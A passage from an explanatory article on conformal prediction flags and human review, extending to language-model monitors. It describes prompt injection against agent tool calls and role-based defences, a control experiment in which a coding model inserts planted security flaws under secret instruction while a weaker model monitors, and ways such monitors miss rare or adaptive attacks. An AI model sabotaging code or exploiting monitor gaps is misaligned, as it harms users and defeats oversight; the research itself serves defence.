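Average set sizes and flag rates can be misleading in the same way as average coverage. Suppose the software flags 15% of group A's easy cases and 55% of its hard ones, compared with 10% and 45% for group B. If 80% of A's cases are easy but only 20% of B's are, the overall flag rates are 23% for A and 38% for B. B appears to get more review, even though A gets more for both easy and hard cases. *Tilted Mondrian* (Gao, Liu and colleagues, 2026) reweights both groups to a common mix of cases before comparing their set sizes. It also adjusts the nonconformity scores to narrow gaps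 within finer categories, such as occupations, while keeping the coverage guarantee for each group.

### Is more review a burden or a protection?

Tasar notes that whether unequal flagging is harmful depends on the setting, the quality of the reviewers and how many cases they can handle. A flag can delay a loan until a promotional interest rate has expired, or a job offer until someone else has filled the position. It can also give a biased official a chance to intervene. But a flag may lead to treatment for a patient whom the model would have wrongly declared healthy.

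For errors, though not for delays, a simple expression captures this:

final error rate in a group = share of missed cases + flag rate × reviewers' error rate on flagged cases

With two possible answers, no empty sets and equal coverage, the first term is the same for every group. If reviewers make mistakes equally often in each group, the group with more flags has more errors. The gap is wider if reviewers are also less accurate on that group's cases, which seems likely because the age groups that were difficult for the model in the photograph experiment were also difficult for people. In one of Tasar's simulations, reviewers were right 85% of the time for one group and 95% for the other, and the extra flags made the gap in final accuracy up to 2.2 times as large.

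Even so, a group gains from extra flags whenever reviewers are more accurate on the newly flagged cases than the model was. In the heart attack survey, 126 extra flags per 1,000 people over 60 reduced the number of missed cases by 83. The model was wrong on about two-thirds of the newly flagged cases, so a reviewer who was right half the time would have been more accurate.

### How reliable are the reviewers?

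Reviewers can be far less reliable when software makes a wrong suggestion. The review *Augmentation or erosion?* describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms with suggestions that supposedly came from an AI. The first ten suggestions were right in order to build trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. When the suggestion was wrong, the share of correct ratings fell from about 80% to 20% among inexperienced radiologists and from 82% to 46% among very experienced ones. The setup was artificial, so these figures don't show how often wrong suggestions mislead radiologists in clinics.

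Other studies differ on how much clinicians rely on AI. *Clinicians’ Trust in AI-Based Clinical Recommendations Across Controlled Primary Care–Style Clinical Vignettes*, a small experiment with mostly nurses, found that participants accepted half of the incorrect recommendations. It contrasts this with a 2025 study in which 223 dermatologists relied mostly on their own judgement. *Human-AI Collaboration in Healthcare*, a review of 57 studies, found over-reliance or related biases in ten of them. In others, clinicians dismissed alerts or trusted the AI too little.

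When there are only two possible answers, a set containing both doesn't favor either one, so over-reliance may be less of a problem with conformal flags, unless the screen also shows which answer the model rated more likely. When there are more than two possible answers and the right one is missing from the set, a reviewer might not consider answers outside it.

Reviewers' beliefs about the error rate may also affect how much they check. *Counting the Bandages* (2026) tested a language model as the reviewer, with instructions about the cost of checking and the cost of errors. When the model was told that 3% of drafts had errors, although the true rate was 30%, it looked nothing up in 29 of 40 reviews. A wrong figure reached the client in 22.5% of the briefs, compared with none when the model knew the true rate. People might behave differently, but the result suggests that telling reviewers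 a system is "95% reliable" is risky when they see only its uncertain cases.

Better tools can make review more accurate. In *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments* (2026), an assistant that cited evidence raised human accuracy by 5.3 percentage points in checks of debt cases.

Errors that reviewers fail to correct after a flag can matter as much as errors that are never flagged. *Reducing SNAP Payment Errors at Lower Cost With AI* (2026) simulated checks on payments in the main American food assistance programme, combining AI flags with ordinary review. The target for payment errors was met by 25 jurisdictions when AI detection was weaker, and by 24 when reviewers corrected only 60% of the real errors that the AI flagged. Ordinary review could still catch errors in unflagged cases, but flagged cases got no second check.

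### When a longer queue cancels the benefit

Bartolucci and Vivo (2026), in *Queue & AI*, model how the time spent on a review affects the chance of missing an error. If r is the time per case, the chance is

p(r) = p∞ + (p₀ − p∞) × e^(−κr)

Here p₀ is the chance with no checking, p∞ is the chance that remains however long the reviewer takes, and κ measures the reviewer's skill. In the model, checking one case delays all the others, so it is rational for reviewers to check less when the queue is long. This is a theoretical result, not a measurement of real reviewers.

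Equalizing coverage can mean reviewing many more people from one group than from another. Suppose a clinic has 1,000 patients in an easier group and 1,000 in a harder one, with two possible answers and no empty prediction sets. A single threshold gives the easier group 95% coverage and 200 flags, and the harder group 85% coverage and 400 flags. The clinic then raises the harder group's threshold until its coverage is also 95%, leaving the easier group's unchanged. The harder group's unflagged errors fall from 150 to 50, but its flags rise to 700, so the total review queue grows from 600 to 900.

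Let reviewers be wrong half the time if they don't check at all and 5% of the time if they check for as long as they like, with κ at 0.2 per minute. The table divides a fixed amount of staff time equally among the flagged cases:

| Staff time | Thresholds | Minutes per flagged case | Reviewers' error rate | Final errors, harder group | Final errors, easier group |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 hours | Single | 10 | 11% | 194 | 72 |
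| 100 hours | Separate | 6.7 | 17% | 168 | 84 |
| 50 hours | Single | 5 | 22% | 236 | 93 |
| 50 hours | Separate | 3.3 | 28% | 247 | 106 |

With 100 hours of review time, equal coverage prevents 26 errors in the harder group, but it would have prevented 67 if reviewers still had ten minutes per case. The easier group has 12 more errors, although its threshold and flags haven't changed, because its flagged cases now share the reviewers' time with 300 more from the harder group. Both groups have 50 missed cases, yet the harder group still has twice as many final errors.

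With 50 hours for review, equal coverage leaves both groups worse off. The harder group has 100 fewer missed cases, but hurried reviewers make about 110 more mistakes on that group's flagged cases.

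## What is missed when the flag watches language models and agents?

In most of the medical examples, a case is one patient and the possible answers are a short list of diagnoses. When software checks the output of a language model, the designer has to decide what counts as a case and as an answer. These choices affect which errors can go unnoticed in an average.

| What the flag checks | Case | Possible answers | Groups that may do badly |
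|---|---|---|---|
| An agent's action | A whole tool call, or one field in it | Allow or block | Rare, dangerous fields |
| An exam answer from debating models | One question | The listed options | Subjects |
| A moderation decision | One post | Harmful or harmless | Kinds of harm |
| A judge model's grade | One text and one criterion | The ratings on the scale | Weak texts, particular source documents |
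| A free-text answer | One question | The different answers the model gave when asked repeatedly | Questions about obscure facts |

### Tool calls with one dangerous field

An agent acts by sending tool calls, structured requests that name an operation and fill in its fields. A payment call, for example, has fields for the account and the amount. Text hidden in an email can trick the agent into paying a different account, an attack called prompt injection.

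If each call counts as one case, its loss might be the share of its fields that an attacker changed and the software let through. A ten-field call with a hijacked recipient then has a loss of only 0.1. *Beyond Aggregate Risk* (Rahman, Rahman and colleagues, 2026) shows that this measure can hide frequent failures in rare fields. In its data, about 12% of fields were "targets", such as recipients and accounts. By the same alpha/p bound that applies to patients, an average limit of 1% over all fields allows a violation rate of up to 1% / 0.12, or about 8%, among targets.

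A controller that uses only the average loss can't distinguish violations in recipients from violations in email text. To guarantee a 1% limit for targets, it would have to keep the average over all fields below 0.12%, so it would block many more harmless fields.

Rahman and colleagues instead give each role its own threshold. They use conformal risk control, which limits the average of a chosen loss rather than the chance that a prediction set omits the right answer:

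1. Assign each field a role, such as target, credential, command or content.
2. Score the field by how much more it resembles untrusted text than the user's own request.
3. For each role, find the highest threshold at which (violations let through in calibration + 1) / (n + 1) is within the role's limit, where n is its number of calibration fields.
4. Allow a new field if its score is at or below its role's threshold. Otherwise, restore a trusted value if there is one, or block the call or send it to a person.

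With 500 calibration fields and a limit of 1%, a threshold can let through up to four violations and still pass the test. With fewer than 99 fields, even a threshold that lets through none fails. Targets had between 145 and 531 calibration fields per model, but credentials, such as passwords, had at most 22, so Rahman and colleagues pooled credentials with targets and commands.

The 1% guarantee then holds for the pool as a whole. If credentials made up 5% of it, their violation rate could be as high as 20%. None of the credential violations got through, but the tests included only about 91 credential fields across all six models. Even if those fields were independent, a true rate of 3% would produce no violations in a sample of that size about 6% of the time.

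The tests replayed recorded runs of six language models under attack:

| | No defence | One threshold for whole calls | Separate thresholds by role |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attacked runs in which a high-risk field leaked | 39.7% | 6.0% | 0.0% |
| Harmless fields changed or blocked | 0% | 16.4% | 30.6% |
| Tasks completed if the software rejects suspicious calls | 35.1% | 27.4% | 9.9% |
| Tasks completed if it restores trusted values | 35.1% | 35.0% | 25.2% |

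This comparison favours separate thresholds on safety, because their limit for targets was 1% or 2%, while the whole-call method's limit was 10%. In a fairer test, Rahman and colleagues tuned several single-threshold methods to a 1% limit for targets. For some of these methods, missed target violations still made up as much as 21.2% of all target fields, compared with at most 0.3% for separate thresholds. The detector in that test had access to the attacker's text, which a real detector wouldn't have.

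The most extreme failure was on InjecAgent, a collection of simulated attacks. The whole-call method's overall violation rate was only 2.9%, below the 10% limit, yet it let through every attack on a target field.

Separate thresholds can fail in the same way when attacks are rare. The violation rate for a role is the share of its fields that are attacked multiplied by the share of those attacks that get through. In the main tests, roughly 85% to 94% of the fields were attacked, so the violation rate was close to the share of attacks that got through. If only 1% of target fields were attacked, the software could let every attack through and still meet a 1% limit. Calibrating on attacked fields alone avoids this, but requires enough labelled attacks of the kind the agent will face.

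The limit also applies to each field rather than to a whole task. If each target field has a 1% chance of letting a violation through, independently of the others, a task with 50 target fields has a 39% chance of letting at least one through. Because the method checks only the contents of fields, it can't catch an agent that picks the wrong tool, skips a step or does things in the wrong order.

### Models that agree on a wrong answer

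Wang and colleagues' debating models had a similar problem in mathematics. Three language models answered ten-option exam questions in eight subjects over four rounds. After the first round, they saw a summary of each other's reasoning from the previous round. In each round they gave a probability for every option. The software averaged these probabilities, calibrated a separate threshold for each subject and applied the standard flag rule.

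With alpha at 0.05, the final-round flag caught 480 of the 586 questions on which all three models agreed on a wrong answer. This is the 81.9% mentioned earlier, and it leaves 106 errors. The table counts only questions with a unanimous answer; the last column follows from the reported counts and percentages:

| Subject | Wrong answers | Wrong answers flagged | Wrong answers not flagged | Right answers flagged | Unflagged error rate |
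|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Law | 162 | 97.5% | 4 | 95.9% | 22% |
| Psychology | 68 | 91.2% | 6 | 43.3% | 3% |
| Health | 67 | 88.1% | 8 | 69.3% | 7% |
| Engineering | 83 | 88.0% | 10 | 41.1% | 4% |
| Chemistry | 63 | 82.5% | 11 | 18.8% | 3% |
| Physics | 58 | 70.7% | 17 | 8.4% | 3% |
| Economics | 50 | 62.0% | 19 | 26.5% | 7% |
| Mathematics | 35 | 11.4% | 31 | 0.6% | 5% |

Coverage ranged from 93.5% to 96.4% across subjects, close to the 95% target. But the mathematics test had 676 questions, so a target miss rate of 5% allows about 34 misses, and the models gave the same wrong answer to only 35 questions. The flag could therefore meet its target while leaving nearly all of these errors unflagged. A fixed rule that flagged every question with a top probability below 0.95 would have caught 60% of these errors, but it would also have flagged 6.3% of the right answers.

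The flag caught the highest share of errors in law because it sent almost every law question to a person. Only 18 unanimous answers went unflagged, and four of those were wrong. Eighteen answers are too few for a precise error rate, but they show that catching a high share of errors does not make the unflagged answers safe.

Debate can also remove the disagreement that might have raised a flag. The models initially disagreed on 1,963 questions and later agreed on a wrong answer for 469 of them. A reviewer who checked every initial disagreement would have seen all 469, but also the other 1,494 questions.

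A stricter alpha doesn't solve this. When the models are confidently wrong after debate, they assign the right answer a probability near zero. With alpha at 0.01, such questions push the threshold close to 1, so nearly every option stays in the set. The sets for law questions contained an average of 9.2 of the ten options, and none contained only one.

The 81.9% figure also covers only the last round. A system that saves time by acting as soon as a round produces a one-answer set may have acted on some of the 480 errors before the final flag caught them. The coverage guarantee holds only for a round chosen in advance, so it doesn't apply to this shortcut. Wang and colleagues also looked at questions where the models hadn't all agreed on the wrong answer, and found only two wrong one-answer sets among 4,158 questions in the final round.

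When one of the three models was replaced with another, the flag caught 77.4% of unanimous errors across five subjects. It again did worst in mathematics, where it caught 16.2%. On LogiQA, a set of four-option logic questions, the flag based on the original three models caught 90.8% of the errors but also flagged 74.2% of the unanimous right answers.

*Budgeted Act-or-Defer Multi-Agent LLM Deliberation with Local Reliability Bounds*, a follow-up by Wang, Xie and colleagues, uses localized calibration to decide when to act. The system finds similar debates in the calibration data, calculates a lower bound on how often their answers were right, and acts only if this bound is high enough. It automated up to 84% of questions with up to 96% accuracy on some datasets, and mostly deferred to people on harder ones. The guarantee depends on assumptions about how well the similar debates represent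 the new one.

### Harmful posts that a moderator passes

Moderation software usually chooses between two labels, such as harmful and harmless, and harmful posts are often rare. As with rare diseases, coverage can therefore be high even if most harmful posts pass without review.

*Safety-Flag* (Hu, 2026) compared language models as moderators on about 1,400 items, roughly half of them harmful, from seven public test sets. None of the models was conformally calibrated, so the results show the errors a conformal flag would have to catch, but not how well it would work.

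OLMo-2-7B, a small open model, passed 54% of harmful items, while Llama-3.1-8B passed only 8% but labelled 85% of harmless items as harmful. For example, OLMo passed "disabled children should not be allowed in public schools", which contains no slur or swear word. Two other models correctly labelled it as harmful.

Hu gives no confidence score for that sentence, but OLMo was generally overconfident about harmful items. The average gap between its confidence and its accuracy was 31 percentage points on those items, compared with 6 on harmless ones. Hu then simulated sending the half of items with the lowest confidence to human reviewers:

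| Model | Error rate on all items | Error rate on the half without review |
|---|---|---|
| OLMo-2-7B | 32% | 25% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 17% | 8% |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 14% | 4% |

With two possible answers, a conformal flag that uses one threshold and the plain probability score is only a confidence cut-off, so at the same flag rate it would leave the same half of the items unflagged. For OLMo, coverage would be about 88%, and a quarter of the unflagged decisions would be wrong. Temperature scaling made the models' confidence much more accurate but, as expected, didn't change which items had the lowest confidence.

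A separate threshold for harmful items could catch more of the misses, but it would also send more harmless posts to review, and its guarantee would hold only on average across harmful items. If most calibration examples contain slurs, the threshold can meet its target while missing nearly all exclusionary statements without slurs.

Specialised moderation models can have the same problem. ShieldGemma, whose policy covers four kinds of harm, missed 50% of harmful items, and Llama Guard 3 missed 35%. Bachar and colleagues also found that asking their moderation models to reason before deciding made them more confident and worse calibrated, so they left reasoning out of their main results.

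### Judges that grade on a scale

In *Diagnosing LLM Judge Reliability*, four language models graded 240 summaries of news articles from 1 to 5 for coherence, relevance, consistency and fluency. The right answer was the rounded average of three people's ratings. Coverage was between 92.8% and 100% in all 16 combinations of judge and criterion, above the 90% target.

This is what the theory predicts, because each combination had its own threshold and the test summaries came from the same collection as the calibration summaries. Whole-number ratings also produce many ties, which tend to push coverage above the target. In other studies, the under-covered groups usually shared a threshold with easier cases. *Diagnosing LLM Judge Reliability* doesn't report coverage for finer groups, such as badly written summaries, particular articles or the systems that wrote the summaries. With only 120 test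 summaries per combination, most would be too small for a precise estimate.

High coverage also came with very large sets. For relevance, the average set held about three of the five ratings. For fluency and consistency, it held between 4.5 and 5 of the five, so the conformal step added almost no information to the grade.

The study's rule, mentioned earlier, accepts a grade if at most two ratings remain. Its nonconformity score is the distance between the judge's rating and people's rating, so with a threshold of 1 the set contains the judge's rating and its neighbours:

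| Judge's rating | Ratings in the set | Accepted? |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 4, 5 | yes |
| 4 | 3, 4, 5 | no |
| 3 | 2, 3, 4 | no |
| 2 | 1, 2, 3 | no |
| 1 | 1, 2 | yes |

The rule accepts only the highest and lowest ratings, because the ends of the scale cut their sets short. A poor summary therefore passes if the judge wrongly gives it a 5, but not if it gets a 4. If the threshold is 2 or more, every set has at least three ratings and the rule accepts nothing.

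For a given judge and criterion, the size of the set depends only on the judge's rating. The study found that different judges tended to produce large sets for the same summaries and concluded that those summaries were harder to grade, but the judges may simply have given them similar ratings. Set size correlated with error at 0.58 across all the data, but only between −0.01 and 0.34 within a single criterion, so much of the overall correlation seems to come from differences between criteria.

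A second test in the same study suggests that some articles deserve separate attention. The judges compared summaries in pairs, and the researchers looked for contradictions in which A beat B, B beat C and C beat A. On average, 0.8% to 4.1% of possible triples were contradictory. But between a third and two-thirds of the articles had at least one contradictory triple, depending on the judge and criterion, and one article had a rate of 30%.

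### Right answers that the model never gives

When a model chooses from a fixed list of answers, a high enough threshold always puts the right one in the prediction set. This isn't true for free text, because nobody can list every possible answer. Methods for free text usually ask the model the same question many times, group answers with the same meaning, and build the set from these groups. If none of the sampled answers is right, the set won't contain the right answer at any threshold.

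Azizi (2026), in *Matchability-Aware Conformal Prediction for Open-Ended Language Model Generation*, gives the resulting limit:

coverage ≤ share of questions with a right answer among the samples

If the model produces a right answer for only 40% of a group's questions, coverage in that group can't exceed 40%, even if the target is 90%.

Azizi tested three small models on six sets of questions, with 50 sampled answers per question and a coverage target of 90%. In 16 of the 18 combinations of model and question set, coverage was exactly at this limit, and only two combinations reached the target. On SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions, coverage was 37%, 34% and 21% for the three models.

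These failures don't necessarily raise a flag. An infinite threshold sends every case to a person when the possible answers come from a fixed list. But when they are sampled from the model, a question that got the same wrong answer every time has a one-answer set even at that threshold, so the flag can miss it.

Gemma-4-E4B, the weakest model on SimpleQA, produced sets with an average of 1.66 answers. No set was empty, so at least a third of the questions had a one-answer set. Since only 21% of all sets contained the right answer, at least one question in eight got a single wrong answer and no flag. The true share could be much higher.

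A simpler comparison method did far worse. It measured how often the most common answer came up but not whether that answer was right, so the usual guarantee didn't apply. On the same questions, its sets held an average of 1.00 answers, and 82% of them were wrong. A flag based on set size would have caught almost none of the errors.

Mouzouni (2026), in *Black-Box Reliability Certification for AI Agents via Self-Consistency Sampling and Conformal Calibration*, reached a similar conclusion with a method that ranks sampled answers by frequency. In every test, coverage was at least 93% on the questions the model could solve at all, so low overall coverage came from the questions it couldn't.

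More samples help only if the right answer has some chance of appearing. An answer that the model gives 5% of the time has a 40% chance of turning up at least once in 10 samples and a 92% chance in 50. If the model's most common answer is wrong, drawing more samples makes the model look more certain, as Mouzouni points out. Larger models helped somewhat in Azizi's tests, where a model with 8 billion parameters produced at least one right answer for 61% of questions and one with 32 billion did so for 66%.

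Adding a "none of these" option can improve a flag. Azizi trained a detector to add this option when the right answer was probably missing from the samples. The detector added it to 46% of questions, and the right answer was missing in about 57% of those. Coverage rose to 92% when "none of these" counted as correct for questions where no sample was right. Two other methods had slightly higher coverage but added the option to more than 80% of questions.

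Azizi also tried to predict from the question alone whether the model would produce a right answer. Among questions that passed this check, coverage was 74%, compared with 65% overall. Better prediction would help, but any question that wrongly passes lowers the highest coverage the group can reach.

### Long answers with several claims

A long answer can be mostly right but contain one false claim. *Language Models with Conformal Factuality Guarantees* (Christopher Mohri and Tatsunori Hashimoto, 2024) proposes splitting an answer into claims, scoring each one, and removing those that score below a calibrated threshold. With the allowed error rate, alpha, set to 0.1, at least 90% of the shortened answers should contain no false claims.

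This guarantee again holds only on average, so every shortened answer about a rare topic could still contain an error. John Cherian, Isaac Gibbs and Emmanuel Candès addressed this in *Large Language Model Validity via Enhanced Conformal Prediction Methods* (2024) by adapting the earlier regression method of Gibbs and colleagues to let the threshold vary with the topic and other features of the question.

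When the model is often wrong about a topic, a 90% guarantee may require removing nearly the whole answer. Their method can then lower the guarantee, for example to a 70% chance that no false claims remain, and keep more of the answer. This is safe only if readers see the lower figure, because the shortened answer may look as reliable as any other. They also trained the scores to better separate true claims from false ones, so that the filter would remove fewer true claims.

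Two later papers extended the idea. *Multi-Group Uncertainty Quantification for Long-Form Text Generation* (Terrance Liu and Zhiwei Steven Wu, 2024) applied calibration for overlapping groups to generated biographies, grouped by attributes of the person described. *Conformal Language Model Reasoning with Coherent Factuality* (Maxon Rubin-Toles and others, 2025) applied filtering to chains of reasoning. Its filter accounts for how steps depend on each other, so it doesn't keep a conclusion after removing the steps that support it.

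None of these filters automatically sends answers to a person for review. Even if a filter removes every claim from an answer, the result counts as a success because it contains no false claims. Human review requires a separate rule, such as flagging answers that lose more than half of their claims. That rule would still miss an answer whose false claims all scored well.

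## What happens when the cases stop resembling the calibration data?

Nearly every guarantee so far assumes that new cases are exchangeable with the calibration cases. But a clinic's patients, a website's posts and an agent's tasks change over time. If only the proportions of different groups change, setting a separate threshold for each group or reweighting the calibration cases can preserve coverage. If the model starts doing worse within a group, the old calibration data can't reflect that, so the threshold has to be updated using new errors.

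### When only the mix of groups changes

Overall coverage is the average of the groups' coverages, weighted by each group's share of cases. In the earlier example, a single threshold covered 95% of the 900 easy cases and 45% of the 100 hard ones, or 90% overall. If hard cases grow to 40% of the total and nothing else changes, overall coverage falls to 0.6 × 95% + 0.4 × 45% = 75%.

The flag rate gives little warning when cases stop resembling the calibration data. The software still flags 10% of easy cases and 30% of hard ones, so as hard cases become more common, the overall flag rate rises only from 12% to 18%. Of every 1,000 cases, 820 now go unflagged and 250 of those are misses, which raises the error rate among unflagged cases from 11.4% to 30.5%.

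Group-conditional coverage prevents the fall in coverage. If each group has 90% coverage, any mix of the groups does too, as Bhattacharyya and Barber (2024) point out in *Group-Weighted Conformal Prediction*.

The error rate among unflagged cases can still rise. Suppose that, with separate thresholds, the software flags 80% of the hard cases and none of the easy ones. When hard cases grow from 10% to 40% of the total, flags per 1,000 cases rise from 80 to 320. The number of misses stays at 100, but the number of unflagged cases falls from 920 to 680, so their error rate rises from 10.9% to 14.7%.

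### Reweighting the calibration cases

A group with very few calibration cases can't have a useful threshold of its own. An alternative is to keep one threshold for all groups and reweight the calibration set to resemble the new cases. *Conformal Prediction Under Covariate Shift* (2019) introduced a way to do this that weights each calibration score by how much more common such cases have become. If only the mix of groups has changed, the weight is the group's new share divided by its old share.

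In the blood pressure example, if kidney patients grow from 10% to 40% of the clinic's patients, each kidney patient in the calibration set gets a weight of 4 and everyone else gets 0.67. The old threshold of 9.7 mmHg would cover only 76% of the new mix of patients, while the reweighted threshold of 17.3 mmHg covers 90%. But that 90% is again an average, of 75% for kidney patients and almost 100% for the rest.

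Everyone has the same threshold, so the software needs only each group's share of the new patients, not the group of each patient. Bhattacharyya and Barber prove that coverage is at least 1 − alpha minus the largest ratio, across groups, of a group's new share to its number of calibration cases. With 100 kidney patients in the calibration set, the loss of coverage is at most 0.4 percentage points, and with 10 it is at most 4. Estimating the new shares from the group labels of m recent cases lowers the guarantee by at most a further 1/(m+1), or one percentage point for 99 cases.

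*CS-WCP* (Shihab and Afrin, 2026) allows for uncertainty in both the old and the new shares by computing a range for each from samples of old and new cases. If a group's old share is between 8% and 12% and its new share is between 36% and 44%, its weight is between 36/12 = 3 and 44/8 = 5.5. An answer stays in the prediction set if at least one combination of weights within these ranges would keep it.

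They tested this on language models that act as judges, with two possible answers in each case and a 90% coverage target. In 336 constructed tests, three sources of cases swapped shares of 60%, 20% and 20%. In another 336, the calibration cases came from one task and the new cases from another:

| Change | Method | Average coverage | Tests with coverage below 90% | Average set size |
|---|---|---|---|---|
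| Constructed | Ordinary calibration | 95.4% | 44 | 1.65 |
| Constructed | CS-WCP | 97.3% | 13 | 1.74 |
| New task | Ordinary calibration | 88.2% | 128 | 1.61 |
| New task | CS-WCP | 96.2% | 48 | 1.87 |

The extra coverage meant more human review, because the share of one-answer sets in the constructed tests fell from 34.2% to 25.6%. Average coverage and flag rates imply that at most 13.5% of unflagged cases were wrong with ordinary calibration, and at most 10.5% with CS-WCP. Ordinary calibration at an alpha of 0.075 worked almost as well, with 16 tests below 90% coverage, although Shihab and Afrin chose that alpha after seeing the results. When the task changed, CS-WCP would have sent roughly 87% of cases to a person.

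Changing the task also affected more than the mix of groups. An audit using labelled cases from the new task found evidence of changes within the groups in 71 of the 336 tests, and reweighting by group can't correct such changes. The audit found no such evidence in the constructed tests.

### When behaviour within a group changes

Suppose the kidney patients have their own threshold of 24.7 mmHg, which gives them 90% coverage. A new treatment then makes their response less predictable, and the standard deviation of the forecast errors rises from 15 to 25 mmHg. Coverage drops to 68%. The ranges are as wide as before, so a flag for wide ranges doesn't catch any more of these patients. Reweighting can't help, because the old calibration cases don't show how large the new errors are.

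A change in context can make a language model's cases stop resembling the calibration data, even when the questions stay the same. In *Conformity Breaks Conformal Prediction*, Hu and Su (2026) found that coverage across a pooled set of models fell from 90% to about 74% when the models saw peers unanimously backing a wrong answer.

Without new labels, no method can give a useful guarantee against every such change. Shihab and Afrin prove that if there are two possible answers and the relation between features and answers can change in any way, prediction sets must contain at least 2 × (1 − alpha) answers on average. With alpha at 0.1, that means flagging at least 80% of cases, the same minimum as for guaranteeing coverage in every individual case.

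Some current monitors nevertheless use a fixed threshold. *Online Safety Monitoring for LLMs* (Schirmer, Jazbec and colleagues, 2026) describes a monitor in which a second model scores the safety of a language model's output as it appears. If the score falls below the threshold, an alarm can stop the output or send it to a person. The main experiments calibrate the threshold to limit false alarms on safe outputs, assuming future outputs resemble the calibration data. If harmful outputs began to get higher safety scores, the monitor would miss more of them, but the false alarm rate would stay the same.

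### Adjusting the threshold after each error

If the right answer becomes known after each prediction, the software can correct its threshold as it goes. Gibbs and Candès (2021), in *Adaptive Conformal Inference Under Distribution Shift*, replace the fixed alpha with a working miss rate that changes after every case:

next working rate = working rate + γ × (alpha − error)

The error is 1 if the prediction set omitted the right answer and 0 otherwise, and γ is the step size. With alpha at 0.1 and γ at 0.005, a miss lowers the working rate by 0.0045, which makes later sets larger. A correct set raises it by 0.0005, so nine correct sets offset one miss.

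If the working rate falls below 0, the next set includes every answer and can't be a miss. If it rises above 1, the next set is empty and must be one. The working rate therefore never goes far outside the range from 0 to 1, which limits how far the number of misses can drift from its target. After any sequence of T cases, the observed miss rate differs from alpha by at most

(max(starting rate, 1 − starting rate) + γ) / (γ × T)

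This holds without any assumptions about the data, but the limit tightens slowly. With the same values and a starting rate of 0.1, the limit is 18 percentage points after 1,000 cases and 1.8 after 10,000. A step size of 0.05 lowers the limit to 1.9 points after 1,000 cases but makes the sets swing more between too large and too small.

Gibbs and Candès tested the adaptive method on forecasts of how much share prices would fluctuate. During the 2008 financial crisis, the ranges with a fixed alpha often failed to cover the fluctuations in the share price of Fannie Mae, an American mortgage company. With the adaptive method, coverage over any two-year period differed from 90% by about as much as chance alone would produce.

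When the data are stable, this constant correction does some harm. With alpha at 0.1, even the ideal threshold produces a number of misses in 10,000 cases that varies by chance around 1,000, with a standard deviation of 30. To keep the total much closer to 1,000, a method has to move away from the ideal threshold, for instance by enlarging its sets after a run of chance misses. *The cost of enforcing long-run coverage* (Gui, Barber and Ma, 2026) proves that a method can avoid this harm if the permitted gap between the observed miss rate and alpha after T cases shrinks no faster than 1/√T. The method can then match the accuracy of ordinary conformal prediction on stable data, up to a constant factor. With a constant step size, adaptive conformal inference enforces a much tighter limit, proportional to 1/T.

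### Errors concentrated in one group

An average over time can hide a badly covered group, just as an average over patients can. If the software misses every case in a group that makes up a tenth of the total and covers all the others, the method makes a correction after each miss, but the nine correct sets that typically come before the next miss cancel it out.

*Parameter-Free and Group Conditional Online Conformal Prediction* (Bharti, Pal and colleagues, 2026) reports simulations with 50 groups and coverage targets of 90% or more. A method that controlled only the overall average coverage achieved 70% or less in some groups.

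Multivalid methods, such as the sequential one by Bastani and colleagues, control coverage over time in each named group. Several newer methods give each group its own adjustment to the threshold and, after each case, update only the adjustments for the groups that case belongs to. Most need a step size chosen in advance. Bharti and colleagues found that a step size that worked well in a stable period could lead to long runs of misses when a rare group's errors suddenly grew. Their method, POGO, needs no step size and reacted faster. In theory it can also protect rarer groups, but its coverage on hospital stays and share prices was 1 to 2 percentage points below target.

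*The Relationship between No-Regret Learning and Online Conformal Prediction* (2025) proves its results on group coverage only for groups whose membership doesn't depend on the current prediction. Those results don't apply to the unflagged cases as a group, because whether a case is flagged depends on that prediction.

### Adjusting how cautious an agent is

Conformal decision theory applies the same kind of correction to actions. *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (Overman and Bayati, 2026) uses it to control a coding agent. Several weaker models score each possible action and a safe default. The software adds up how much their scores for the action differ from their scores for the default, multiplies the total by a caution level, and subtracts the result from the action's estimated usefulness. It then takes the action with the highest result. The caution level for the next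 decision rises after harm and falls slightly after a safe outcome.

In the main test, Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote three patches for each of 300 real software issues. About half the time, the most thorough patch came with a secret instruction to insert a security flaw. Ten calls to a weaker model, Claude Haiku 4.5, reviewed each patch:

| Target rate of sabotaged patches | Issues where the software chose a sabotaged patch | Issues solved |
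|---|---|---|
| Always the safe default | 0% | 12.0% |
| 1% | 1.3% | 13.0% |
| 5% | 5.0% | 14.3% |
| 10% | 9.7% | 15.3% |
| 20% | 17.0% | 17.7% |
| No oversight | 55.0% | 29.0% |

The control also worked in a variant where the chance of sabotage jumped from 20% to 80% partway through, with the observed rate staying within about two percentage points of the target.

However, the software learned immediately whether each chosen patch was sabotaged, because the researchers had planted the flaws. In real use, people would have to find them. If they find each failure up to 100 decisions late, the proven limit on the average harm after 1,000 decisions rises by 10 percentage points.

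A target of 5% also allows about 15 sabotaged patches in 300, and they could all contain the same kind of flaw. With the step size in this test, 19 safe patches cancel out the extra caution from one sabotaged patch. A long safe period therefore makes the system less cautious, and it becomes more cautious again only after some harm has occurred. Overman and Bayati acknowledge that this approach is poorly suited to extremely rare catastrophes.

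### Learning from a few random checks

The methods above also need the right answers for unflagged cases. *Online Conformal Prediction Beyond Feedback* (Skalse, Pona and colleagues, 2026) removes this requirement. For each case, the software either issues a prediction set and gets no feedback on it, or requests the right answer and issues no set. It makes these requests at random with probability T^(−1/3), where T is the number of cases (about 5% for 6,404 cases). Each answer shows which candidate thresholds would have covered that case. The software gives these results extra weight to make up for the cases it didn't check, and increasingly favours thresholds that combine good coverage with small sets.

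One test of the method used a monitor that sorts prompts for language models into one safe category and 13 kinds of risk. The monitor's classifier, trained only on ordinary prompts, had an accuracy of 0.785 on new ordinary prompts but 0.591 on adversarially rewritten ones. With 64 candidate thresholds and the method's coverage setting, β, at 0.75, coverage on the rewritten prompts was 72%, and the sets averaged three categories. Adaptive conformal inference, which was given the correct answer after every prediction, produced somewhat smaller sets at similar coverage.

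The proven minimum is much lower. With M candidate thresholds, expected coverage is at least

β − (2√(ln M) + 1) / T^(1/3)

For this test, that is only 48%. The gap between β and the guarantee falls from 27 percentage points with 6,404 prompts to about 5 with a million.

The guarantee holds even against an adversary who knows the classifier and the algorithm, as long as they choose the whole sequence of prompts in advance. Someone who rewrites a prompt after seeing how the monitor responded to the last one breaks this assumption.

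## How can errors that raised no flag be found?

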